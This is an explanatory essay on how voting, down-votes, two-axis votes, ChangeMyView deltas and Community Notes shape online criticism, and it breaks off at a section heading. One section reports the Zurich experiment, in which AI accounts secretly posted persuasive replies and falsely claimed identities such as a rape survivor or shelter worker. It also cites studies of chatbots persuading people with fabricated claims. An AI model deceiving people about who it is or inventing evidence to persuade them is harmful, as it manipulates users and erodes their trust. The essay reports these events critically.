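In *Social influence bias*, published in *Science* in 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor describe a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit. They gave some comments an up-vote, some a down-vote and the rest no vote. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the next person to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to rate it favorably. Up-voted comments ended with average scores 25% higher than those given no vote, and were 30% more likely to reach a very high score.

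A false down-vote attracted more down-votes, but it also led other readers to add up-votes to correct it, and the two effects canceled out in the final scores.

The extra up-votes could have come from a positive score attracting voters who like everything. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers followed the same users over time to check this. They found little sign of it, but the same kinds of people did vote up more often. Seeing the score therefore seems to have changed some people's opinions, or at least their votes.

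Herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not of economics, information technology or general news. Duncan Watts, a Microsoft researcher who had studied social influence, told MIT News that the correction of down-votes would make more sense if the site's threads were generally positive.

Glenski and Weninger got a different result on Reddit. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their software assigned 93,019 new posts and 96,486 new comments to receive an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing, with a random delay of up to an hour. It recorded the scores four days later, and the researchers then subtracted their own votes.

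| Effect on the average final score | Random up-vote | Random down-vote |
|---|---|---|
| News site, comments | +25% | No lasting change |
| Reddit, posts | +11% | -5% |
| Reddit, comments | No clear change | -37% |

Readers on Reddit did not correct the effect of a false down-vote, and the way Reddit ranks comments may explain why. The site that Muchnik and colleagues studied ordered comments by time, so a vote changed a comment's score but not its place on the page. On Reddit, a down-vote can also move a comment below others, where fewer people see it and can correct the score. One annoyed opponent who votes quickly could therefore hide a sound correction from most readers.

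The 37% figure is uncertain. The software was equally likely to choose each treatment, but the published counts are 35,704 up-voted comments, 31,830 down-voted ones and 28,952 controls. Chance would almost never produce gaps that wide, so there must have been an error in assigning or tracking comments. If the missing comments differed from the others, the comparison is biased. The counts for posts are nearly equal, so the smaller effects on posts are more trustworthy. A few very popular comments also made the averages unstable, and one version of the analysis did find that an up-vote raised comments' scores.

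Voters don't seem to notice any of this. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little effect on their own.

### A trial in parallel worlds

*A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (Gaffney et al., 2026) describes a newer experiment, planned to test three ranking rules in a trending-news feed on Bluesky and measure how much luck affects the outcomes. The researchers expected about 9,000 users, divided at random among nine "worlds", three for each rule. The ranking changes were due to run from June 23 to September 23, 2026, and the trial is scheduled to end in March 2027. The registration contains no results.

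A post enters all the worlds at the same time. If it becomes popular in one and sinks in another under the same rule, the difference must come from who happened to see it first and what they did, not from the post itself. Posts drop out of the feed within 48 hours, so the experiment repeats this test many times.

One rule ranks posts by the reactions they have received. The other two divide reactions by the number of times people saw the post, so that a post doesn't win simply because it has already been near the top. That creates a problem with new posts, as a single like from two viewers is a rate of 50%. The remedy is to add some imaginary viewers who react at the average rate. With $x$ reactions from $n$ viewers, an average rate of $r$ and $k$ imaginary viewers, the smoothed rate is

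$$\frac{x + kr}{n + k}$$

If the average rate is 2% and $k$ is 10, the new post scores 10%, still far above an established post with 40 reactions from 1,000 viewers, which scores 4%. With $k$ at 100, the new post falls to 2.9% and the established one leads with 3.8%. Light smoothing gives new posts a chance but makes the ranking depend more on luck. Gaffney and colleagues expect a similar trade-off, in which rules that spread attention more evenly also make success less predictable.

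The trial will be less informative about criticism. It measures a post's quality by reactions to it in a separate time-ordered feed, and it counts replies as positive reactions, with the same weight as likes. A post that draws a hundred angry replies could therefore count as high quality.

### What down-votes do to authors

A few unfair down-votes might be acceptable if down-votes led people to write better comments. Cheng and colleagues looked for this effect in complete records from the comment sections of CNN, the political site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. The records covered 42 million comments and 140 million votes from March 2012 to August 2013.

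The researchers first trained a model to predict, from a comment's words alone, what share of its votes would be up-votes, and used the prediction as a measure of quality. They then paired commenters who had similar histories and had written comments of equal predicted quality, but had received very different votes. CNN alone supplied 35,640 pairs. Finally, they compared each commenter's next three comments.

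The commenters with the worse votes then wrote worse comments, while those with the better votes showed no consistent change. Commenters' posting rate rose 30% after a negative evaluation, rose 20% after a positive one and fell 15% after they got no votes. Commenters who had been voted down also voted others down more in the following week. Cheng and colleagues suggest that ignoring bad comments might work better than punishing them.

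The study also found that readers treated these authors more harshly afterward. On CNN, the share of up-votes on their later comments in the same thread was 48 percentage points lower than the text model predicted. Some of that gap may come from the model's errors, but it is consistent with the idea that a badly received comment makes readers harsher on the author's later ones.

Cheng and colleagues called a comment "negative" if its share of up-votes was in the lowest quarter among comments with at least ten votes. The cutoff was 73% on CNN and 96% on Breitbart. The term is therefore misleading, since many of the "punished" commenters had received mostly up-votes.

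The pairs may also have differed in ways the model couldn't detect. Its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual votes (0.22), so it could give a sarcastic insult and a fair remark similar scores. If the insult came from someone in the middle of a quarrel, their next three comments would probably be bad regardless of the votes.

Matching could even have created part of the decline. Before matching, the average predicted quality on CNN was 0.885 for well-received comments and 0.810 for the others. In the matched pairs it was 0.828 for both, so the researchers had selected better-than-average comments from the lower group and worse-than-average comments from the well-received group. Writers in the lower group would tend to return to their normal level with or without down-votes. Writers in the well-received group should have improved for the same reason, but they didn't clearly do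 so, so matching is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

A 2026 study of Reddit by Varad Deolankar, Jessica Fong and S. Sriram, which Dolan describes, supports one of these findings and challenges the other. It covered 17,525 users and nearly two million comments over 61 days. To separate the effect of down-votes from the traits of the people who get them, the researchers assumed that people notice a loss more when it changes the first digit of their karma. For example, a fall from 101 to 99 looks worse than a fall from 102 to 100, though both are two-point losses.

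Users who had the more noticeable karma loss posted more afterward, as in the older study. They seemed to be trying to win the karma back, since they posted more only until it had recovered. They also kept posting in the communities that had voted them down. But when votes pushed a strongly worded comment below zero, its author tended to use milder language the next time the same topic came up. The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* reports that praise did not moderate language in the same way.

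Milder criticism isn't necessarily better. A user who wrote "this is dangerously wrong" about a false medical claim might write "I'm not sure about this" next time, which would count as more moderate but help readers less. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because one measured how well readers were predicted to receive the text and the other measured its intensity.

Removing the down-vote altogether gave a result closer to the older study. In *Fewer Reviews but Better Content*, Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai (2026) found that after a restaurant review site disabled the down-vote, users wrote fewer reviews, but the content was better. They note that people often misuse down-votes to discourage particular authors. But restaurant reviewers rarely need other users to point out errors of reasoning, so a site for arguments could lose more by removing the down-vote.

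### A second vote for agreement

LessWrong kept the down-vote and added another vote beside it, after first trying a more elaborate system in a discussion thread. *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022) let readers rate each comment overall and on four further scales: whether it was true, whether it was clear, whether it hit the mark and whether it sought truth or conflict. They could also add emoji for reactions such as skepticism and empathy. Several users found this overwhelming and complained that the scales overlapped, since a clear comment that seeks the truth is usually also true.

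The forum then tested a simpler version, two-axis voting, on more than 15 threads, and in June 2022 introduced it on all new comment threads. The first vote is the old one, which most users take to mean that they want to see more or less of this kind of comment. It affects the comment's position and the author's karma. The second vote records whether the reader agrees and doesn't affect position or karma.

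The moderators wanted readers to be able to credit a good comment even when many of them thought it was wrong. With only one kind of vote, a reader who found an argument careful but unconvincing had to upvote it, downvote it or not vote. Users had complained for years that people voted on agreement anyway, which drove away visitors with different views.

A hypothetical example shows what the second vote can change. Mara's town now has a forum, where members are debating whether to replace the old water pipes. One comment uses costs and accident figures to argue that the money would prevent more harm if spent on a dangerous road junction. Another just says, "Fix the pipes now!" Of the hundred people who vote on each comment, forty agree with the first and seventy agree with the second.

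With one score, everyone who agrees with a comment votes it up. Of the 60 people who disagree with the comment about the junction, 15 vote it up anyway because it is well argued, and the other 45 vote it down. Nobody who disagrees with the slogan votes it up. With two scores, 45 of those 60 vote the junction comment up as worth reading, while many people who agree with the slogan admit that it adds nothing.

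| Comment | One score | Two scores: worth reading | Two scores: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The junction argument | +10 | +70 | -20 |
| "Fix the pipes now!" | +40 | +10 | +40 |

Using two scores instead of one moves the argument above the slogan and gives the argument's author 70 points instead of 10. Readers can still see that most people reject the conclusion.

All of this depends on the opponents. If a share $s$ of them vote the junction comment up and the rest vote it down, its score for being worth reading is

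$$40 + 60(2s - 1)$$

The comment's score is 10 if a quarter of them vote it up and 70 if three-quarters do. If the second button doesn't change anyone's first vote, the score stays at 10, and the comment's author now also has a public -20.

### What users objected to

Many users welcomed the change, but others disliked making two decisions about every comment. One user, whose comment scored +8 for quality and -9 for agreement, couldn't tell what the numbers meant without knowing how many people had voted. Votes from people with high karma also count for more, and another user saw a single vote take a comment's agreement score to -10.

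Some complaints were about how disagree votes would feel. One user, who had wanted a separate vote on whether a claim was true, thought "disagree" would permanently mark everything an unpopular person wrote as a sign that they didn't belong. Ordinary down-votes didn't bother this user in the same way. Another user took disagreement well as long as the comment scored well for quality. A design meant to protect unpopular critics may therefore drive some of them away.

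Other users thought agreement should affect the ranking. If someone asks which bus goes to the hospital, the best reply is the correct one, and readers' agreement is good evidence that a reply is correct. But in an open debate, ranking by agreement would put the majority's opinion at the top. One user suggested letting each post's author decide how much agreement should count.

Another objection is that a disagree button could replace useful criticism. Before the button, readers who wanted to object had to write a reply, which made them work out what was wrong. Now they might just click. The author would learn that 20 people disagree, but neither the author nor other readers would learn why. This risk seems serious, and a forum could check for it by counting written objections per reader before and after adding the button.

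### Do people really vote on two things?

The Effective Altruism Forum also adopted two-axis voting in 2022. *Overall karma vs agreement karma* finds a strong relationship between the two scores there, with some exceptions. This could mean that the second vote adds little.

Users offered three explanations. Readers may overrate comments they agree with, which is the bias the system was meant to remove. True comments may be both more useful and easier to agree with. Or popular threads may attract more votes of both kinds. If a comment seen by 1,000 people gets 60 points for quality and 45 for agreement, and one seen by 100 people gets 6 and 4, the scores will rise together even if each voter judges quality and agreement separately. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, though dividing each score by the number of voters would remove most of the third effect.

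One user noticed that the comments with the highest agreement scores all defended someone or something, mostly the movement's leaders and their decisions, against criticism. This sample is small and unusual, but it shows why a forum might keep agreement out of its ranking. If agreement had counted, those defenses would have risen further above the criticism they answered.

*System-Generated Requests for Rewriting Proposals* (2016) describes an earlier online discussion system with the same overlap. It asks readers to rate a contribution's quality and their agreement with it separately. The two ratings are independent in theory, but the system's designers found that each depends on the other. Unlike LessWrong, the system uses who agrees with each contribution to group those that seem to express similar ideas, then ranks the contributions within each group by quality. The best argument for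 an unpopular view would therefore rank first in its group, even if the majority's favorite scored higher.

Showing agreement scores can also cause herding. *LessWrong shows you social signals before the comment* notes that readers see the author's name and both scores before they reach the text. It proposes moving the scores below the comment or hiding them for the first hour. Other users replied that they read only a small part of what they scroll past and need the scores to choose what to read. One added that visible scores let them rescue posts that had received an unfair early down-vote, because the site hides posts that reach -5.

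LessWrong has little evidence of its own on this question. Gwern's *LW anchoring experiment* was an informal test that randomly voted posts by eight authors up or down and added a stock comment giving a reason. The groups ended about 10 points apart, but there were too few posts to rule out chance.

### Changing the word on the button

A forum can also keep one button and change its label. "Like" is an awkward word for a reader who thinks an opponent has made a fair point. *Like, Recommend, or Respect?* (Stroud, Muddiman and Scacco, 2017) tested other labels in a news comment section. People shown a "Respect" button were more willing to click it on comments from the other political side than people shown a "Like" button. The "Respect" label makes it easier to reward a critic without endorsing the criticism. Two-axis voting has the same purpose but requires a second decision.

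In *Changing the Incentive Structure of Social Media Platforms to Halt the Spread of Misinformation*, Globig, Holtz and Sharot (2023) offered "trust" and "distrust" buttons in experiments with 951 participants. People used these to separate true posts from false ones better than they did with "like" and "dislike". Participants also shared more true posts relative to false ones when they received trust and distrust as feedback.

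"Distrust" is a more specific criticism than a down-vote because it concerns whether the claim is believable. But the participants had no reason to cheat, whereas people on a real platform could click "distrust" on an accurate correction just because they dislike it.

### Hiding who approved

People may also hold back approval because others can see it. On June 12, 2024, X hid the names of those who liked a post from everyone except its author. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) covers 153,704 posts from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after. It compares accounts that people might be embarrassed to support in public, such as those of politicians, extremists and sex workers, with accounts of actors, singers, gamers and technology commentators.

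Likes for the first group rose by an estimated 1% relative to the second, with a margin of error from -2.3% to 4.4%. Likes also showed no clear change relative to reposts, which stayed public. Chuai and colleagues conclude that the true effect is practically zero. The data rule out a large increase, but the margin of error extends beyond 1%, which they had set as the smallest change worth noticing.

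In a separate survey of 203 X users, people said they would be slightly more willing (3 to 5 points on a 100-point scale) to like posts on subjects such as abortion and immigration if their likes were private. Nearly half of the participants first heard about the change from the survey, so many users may have kept behaving as if their likes were public. The result was similar four months after the change.

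The study covered posts by fairly prominent accounts, and most people who like a senator's post are probably happy for others to know. In a small forum where everyone recognizes the names, someone who wants to up-vote a criticism of their friends may care much more about privacy. X also hid only the names of the people who liked each post and kept showing the number of likes, which can cause herding.

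## ChangeMyView and its reward for changing someone's mind

On ChangeMyView, a discussion forum on Reddit, a user who changes another user's mind gets a point called a delta, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for change. Deltas supplement up-votes and have a narrower meaning, since an up-vote can mean that a reader agreed with a criticism, enjoyed it or likes its author. Kal Turnbull, a Scottish musician, started the forum in January 2013, at 17, after noticing that his friends all held similar views. It had about 211,000 subscribers by early 2016 and 3.8 million by April 2025.

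### How someone earns a delta

A user posts a view that they accept may be wrong and gives their reasons in at least 500 characters. They must start answering replies within three hours. Every direct reply must challenge or question at least one part of the view, while replies further down the thread may agree with it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster replies with a delta sign and explains how and why. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and updates a public leaderboard. Other readers whose views have changed should award deltas too, according to The Next Web (2019).

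If Mara posted her claim about the lead in the tap water on ChangeMyView, the neighbor couldn't thank her in a direct reply, and the moderators would probably remove the insult. The reader who spotted the misplaced decimal point would have a good chance of earning a delta, but nobody would earn one for starting a long quarrel.

The forum also has ordinary votes, which affect the order of the replies. Anyone can vote, but only a person whose own view changed is supposed to award a delta. In a standing note, the moderators discourage down-votes, which they say "don't change views", and ask readers to report comments that break the rules instead.

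*Suggestion implement a change my view feature*, a proposal to bring deltas to LessWrong, argues that deltas also encourage people to admit they have changed their minds. On most platforms, an author gains nothing by conceding a point in public.

### Which arguments won

Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, studied almost everything on the forum from January 2013 to August 2015, including 20,626 posts and about 1.26 million replies. They counted only deltas from the original posters. About 30% of discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster ended with a delta. A single comment is much less likely to earn one. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, reports 11,643 deltas among 1,017,724 comments from the same period, or about one for every 87 comments.

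In discussions that drew at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. This advantage also held among people who had never commented on ChangeMyView before. Some exchange with the poster helped, but long arguments, which engagement-based ranking would have favored, almost never worked. Challengers who wrote five replies in a back-and-forth with the poster succeeded about once in 3,000 attempts, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more succeeded.

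To find out whether wording mattered, Tan and colleagues paired each winning argument with a losing one from the same discussion. They chose the losing argument whose opening reply had the most similar vocabulary, measured by

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in the two replies, leaving out very common words such as "the". If one reply has 40 different words, the other has 50 and they share 18, the similarity is 18/72, or 0.25. The idea was to compare arguments that made roughly the same point to the same person, so that differences in expression would stand out. This gave 3,456 pairs for developing the analysis and 807 for testing it.

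The winning arguments were longer, included more links and used calmer language. They also contained more hedges, such as "it could be the case". The best predictor was how a reply's vocabulary compared with the original post's. Winning replies used fewer of the post's content words, which suggests that they brought in something the poster hadn't considered. A model using only these vocabulary comparisons picked the winner in 65% of the test pairs, compared with about 60% for length alone and 50% for guessing.

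These results are encouraging for anyone who wants criticism to be calm and informative. But Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these features caused the deltas, and they didn't check whether the links supported the arguments. The deltas also don't seem to have made people better at arguing. Frequent challengers had higher success rates than occasional ones, but their rates didn't rise with practice. They may have moved on to harder posts or been persuasive from the start.

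### How much a view has to change

A delta can mark anything from a complete reversal to a small qualification. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes posters who abandon their view, those who revise it, and those who acknowledge a good point without really changing their minds. The LessWrong proposal suggests big and little deltas for this reason.

A delta also doesn't show whether the change lasted. The poster awards it during the discussion, perhaps partly out of politeness to someone who wrote a careful reply, and the forum has no follow-up a month later. Tan and colleagues left open whether a changed attitude leads to changed behavior.

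Much of the later research reuses their archive. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of persuasion by language models, uses it partly because comments written before 2016 can't have come from such models. Researchers can no longer assume that about newer comments.

### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted on the forum with AI accounts to learn how persuasive language models are outside the laboratory. The forum already banned undisclosed AI content. The researchers used the same methods that someone gaming the delta system would use, although they weren't trying to collect deltas for their own sake.

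Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. Software first screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies to a post, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content, and an account posted the winning reply, typically about 15 minutes later.

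| Condition | What the models had to work with | Replies that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalization | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics as guessed from past comments | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community Aligned | The post, with a model trained on comments that had won deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | | 2.7% | 2–3% |

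Profiling the posters made no detectable difference, and imitating past winners seems to have done worse than the models' default way of arguing.

The comparison with humans may overstate the AI's advantage. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because they dropped posts that were later deleted. People who delete a discussion have probably seldom awarded a delta in it, so dropping those posts may have raised the AI success rate. The draft doesn't say whether the human figure also leaves them out. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* gives the researchers' overall totals as 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. That is a rate of 7.7%, about half the average in the draft but still nearly three times the human figure.

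The human baseline also includes hurried replies, while the AI comments had a median length of 226 words and each was the best of 16 candidates. A fairer comparison is with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and the personalized replies did better than about 99% of them. The draft reports that the results held after adjusting for how quickly the accounts replied.

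Other evidence makes a real AI advantage plausible. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters across nearly 19,000 conversations. The advantage seemed to come from giving more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

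### What the accounts told people

Some of the accounts won trust by lying about who they were. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man criticizing Black Lives Matter, and another as a worker at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

Reddit let the moderators release an archive of 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label each comment. In 42.9% of the comments, the account claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience, and every such claim was false because no person was behind the account. About 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research, and 65% appealed to personal experience. Earlier studies had found that most human counterarguments on the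 forum make no claim to authority.

Jaidka and Ahmed didn't test whether the invented identities won more deltas. But a poster can't check whether a stranger works at a shelter, so a made-up experience can earn the same delta as a real one. The explanation that comes with a delta gives the poster's reasons for believing the story, which aren't evidence that it is true. Ordinary voting didn't screen out the accounts either, since they also collected over 10,000 karma.

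### How the forum, Reddit and the university responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025. After more than a month of discussion, the moderators informed the forum on April 26, filed a complaint with the university and asked it to block publication. The researchers apologized for breaking the rule against AI comments but said the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They said disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible.

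The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator. It declined to suppress the findings, saying the study gave important insights and that the risks were minimal, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

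Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the team's conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported. The researchers then issued a fuller apology and decided not to publish.

The university later distanced itself from the project, telling Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterward (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). Its ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024, called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to follow Reddit's rules and inform participants as far as possible. The committee now intends to review such studies more strictly and consult the communities involved beforehand.

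Reddit mainly changed its enforcement. The company told Research Live, for *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure and had since improved its detection tools. That is a better detection record than the draft implies, since the draft says that no user ever raised the suspicion of AI. But Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* fairly asks why, if Reddit knew, it acted only after the moderators complained.

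### Persuasion is not accuracy

Even without fake accounts, someone who talks a poster out of a correct belief gets the same delta as someone who corrects a mistake. The rules also require direct replies to challenge the post, even when its view is correct.

Suppose that a share $r$ of posters start out right about some factual question. A poster who is wrong changes their mind with probability $a$, and one who is right does so with probability $b$. The share of deltas that mark a move toward the truth is then

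$$\frac{(1-r)\,a}{(1-r)\,a + r\,b}$$

Suppose 60% of posters start out right, and arguments change the minds of 30% of the wrong posters and 10% of the right ones. Two-thirds of the deltas, which posters award to people who change their minds, would then reward a correction. If skillful but misleading arguments raise the 10% to 20%, the share falls to half. The delta therefore works well only if true arguments are considerably more persuasive than false ones.

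Language models could narrow that gap. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) describes studies in *Science* and *Nature* in which chatbots persuaded people by overwhelming them with factual claims, some fabricated. A poster who receives twelve claims in one reply is unlikely to check them all.

Defenders of the delta can answer that many posts concern values, where there may be no fact to get wrong. On factual questions, other users can dispute a bad argument in the same discussion, and they can see from the poster's explanation which argument changed the poster's mind. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The delta system is fairly well suited to persuasion in this sense, but it fails when the reason is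 a personal story that nobody can check.

A forum could also compare its members' changes of opinion with those seen in Deliberative Polls, where citizens discuss an issue with balanced information. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx make this comparison for chatbots with a test called DeliberationBench. If the changes of opinion that earn deltas mostly went in the same direction as those in the polls, that would be some evidence that deltas reward good arguments, though it wouldn't show that the arguments were true.

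### Willing participants and busy moderators

People who post on ChangeMyView have asked for criticism, unlike someone who meets a correction while scrolling. Even so, most of the busy discussions in the early data ended without a delta. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, suggests how much the setting matters. One openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot shifted people's attitudes to an economic policy by 0.36 standard deviations, while a chatbot that slipped in counterarguments whenever the topic came up shifted them by only 0.034 over eight weeks. An ordinary feed that adopted the delta would probably produce few awards, and most of them might go to people who already agreed with the author.

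This limits where the delta can work, but a platform could still offer it as an option on individual posts, for authors who want to know whether they've got something wrong. Silent readers who share the author's view may also learn from the replies.

The rules take a lot of work to enforce. Volunteers have to decide whether a direct reply challenges the view, whether a comment is rude, and whether a poster is open to persuasion or just making a speech. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) used the moderators' records to study what happens after they remove a comment. The commenter became less likely to break the rules immediately afterward, but the study found no evidence of broader improvement. So moderators can't expect people to learn from removals until the work is no longer needed.

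Their task is still easier than judging who is right, because they can usually recognize an insult without settling the dispute. It is much harder to tell whether a person wrote a polite, well-argued comment. After the experiment, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether the forum could serve its purpose if users stopped trusting that they were talking to people.

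In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found that a bot broadened the range of arguments even when users knew it was AI. Instead of banning AI altogether, a forum could let labeled bots raise objections but not earn deltas, which would remove one reason for them to invent personal histories. People who wanted deltas would still have a reason to run bots without the label.

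## Community Notes and criticism that opposing sides accept

Community Notes, the system X uses to attach corrections to misleading posts, requires broader agreement than a delta, which requires only one person to change their mind. X shows a correction under a post only if people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch and renamed it in November 2022.

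### From a draft to a published note

To join, a user needs a verified phone number, at least six months on the platform and no recent rule violations. New contributors can only rate other people's notes. Once they earn the right to write, they can propose a note on any post. According to X's guide for developers, a note can have at most 280 characters and must link to a source. The writer must also say whether the post is misleading. Other users can request a note, and X alerts its most successful writers if a post gets enough requests.

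At first only contributors see the note. They rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0. It recalculates the scores every hour. If a note passes, X holds it back briefly and then shows it to everyone directly below the post. X can still remove the note from the post during the two weeks after its writer submitted it. After that, X locks the result.

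If Mara had posted her claim about the tap water on X, the neighbor who spotted the misplaced decimal point could have proposed a note linking to the council's report. Once published, the note would appear wherever the post did, without adding to the post's reply count.

### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

Birdwatch originally published a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. An organized group could meet that standard by itself. The method that replaced it, which *Birdwatch* describes, estimates how much of a note's support comes from its raters' viewpoints and how much comes from the note itself. It predicts each rating as

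$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $i_u$ is the leniency of rater $u$, and $i_n$ is the helpfulness of note $n$. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, $f_u$, by the note's viewpoint, $f_n$. It is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if on opposite sides. The software estimates the viewpoints from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics, by giving similar values to people who rate the same notes in the same way.

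Suppose four people rate two notes. Ann, Ben and Cal usually agree with each other and have a viewpoint of 1, while Dee usually disagrees with them and has a viewpoint of -1. The mean and leniency add up to 0.4 for each person.

| | Viewpoint | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | Helpful | Helpful |
| Ben | 1 | Helpful | Helpful |
| Cal | 1 | Helpful | Not helpful |
| Dee | -1 | Not helpful | Helpful |
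| Note's viewpoint | | 0.50 | -0.17 |
| Note's helpfulness | | 0.10 | 0.43 |

Three of the four found each note helpful, so a simple vote would treat the notes alike. But viewpoint fully explains the ratings of the first note. The model predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for Ann, Ben and Cal, and 0.4 + 0.1 - 0.5 = 0 for Dee. Viewpoint can't explain why Dee and two of her usual opponents all liked the second note, so the model attributes most of that support to the note's helpfulness.

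If Dee had never rated the first note, either its helpfulness or its viewpoint could explain the three remaining ratings. The model penalizes large values five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint, so it still gives the note a viewpoint of about 0.5 and a helpfulness of about 0.1. A note that only one side has rated therefore scores about as badly as one that the other side has rejected.

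To appear in public, a note currently needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40, a viewpoint score between -0.5 and 0.5, and a minimum number of favorable ratings, and it must pass some other checks (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). X also runs several variants of the model, including one added in November 2025 that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

The second note clears 0.40 in this simplified example, but four ratings would not be enough in practice. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty now works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that pull a note's helpfulness towards zero. If a note has $k$ real ratings, which on average exceed what leniency and viewpoint predict by $\bar r$, its helpfulness is roughly

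$$i_n = \bar r \cdot \frac{k}{k + 9}$$

The second note's 0.43 would shrink to about 0.13. A note with nine ratings needs an average excess of 0.80 to pass, and one with 50 ratings needs 0.47. This shrinking keeps X from publishing notes because of a few lucky ratings, but it also delays good notes that few people have seen. It can also make a favorable rating lower a note's score, if the rating is only slightly better than the model predicted for that rater.

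### Earning and losing the right to write

New contributors start with a "Rating Impact" of zero and can write notes once it reaches five. Twitter explained in 2022 that they raise it by rating notes the same way the system eventually labels them. A writer whose notes keep getting the "Not Helpful" label loses points and can temporarily lose the ability to write notes.

Contributors with a poor record can also lose their influence over other people's notes. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* describes an earlier version of the rules, in which the final scoring ignored raters who matched the eventual label less than 66% of the time and writers with fewer than five helpful notes for every unhelpful one. Approving a clearly abusive note canceled out ten correct ratings. To stop people from copying known results, the system judged raters only on ratings they made within 48 hours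 and before the note had a label.

Community Notes rewards criticism by publishing it, and provoking a fight doesn't help a writer earn that reward. Thirty angry replies might raise an ordinary post in a ranked feed, but a note will stay hidden if that many angry raters from the other side reject it. The reward is small, since notes earn no money and contributors are anonymous, so a good note brings its writer no followers. Even so, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that having a first note published makes new writers about 5% more likely to continue.

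A weakness of the reward for raters is that a contributor who believes a note is true but expects others to reject it can protect their record by rejecting it too. Alimohammadi and colleagues argued in 2026 that such consensus systems push minority raters towards the majority view, and proposed weighting raters by demonstrated reliability instead.

### What Twitter's tests found

Twitter's researchers tested the method by surveying 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021 and 15,935 in April 2022. Everyone saw a potentially misleading tweet, and a randomly chosen group also saw a note. In December, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim than people who saw no note, compared with 22% less likely for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. In April, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 26% less likely to agree than people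 who saw no note.

The lower figure is safer to rely on because Twitter had used the December survey to choose among competing algorithms, and an algorithm chosen for its results in a survey tends to look better in that survey than it is. The April survey also included some notes that fell short of the standard for public display, which may have made the effect smaller.

The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, but nearly 80% of Democrats called the chosen notes helpful, compared with almost half of Republicans. Notes reduced agreement with a tweet's claim but didn't clearly change whether people called the tweet accurate. The researchers suspected this was because some readers accepted the correction but still felt that the tweet expressed a larger truth.

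In a separate randomized test on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. All of these results come from Twitter's research on its own product, but random assignment makes them fairly convincing, and outside researchers later found effects in the same direction.

### Reposts, deletions and delay

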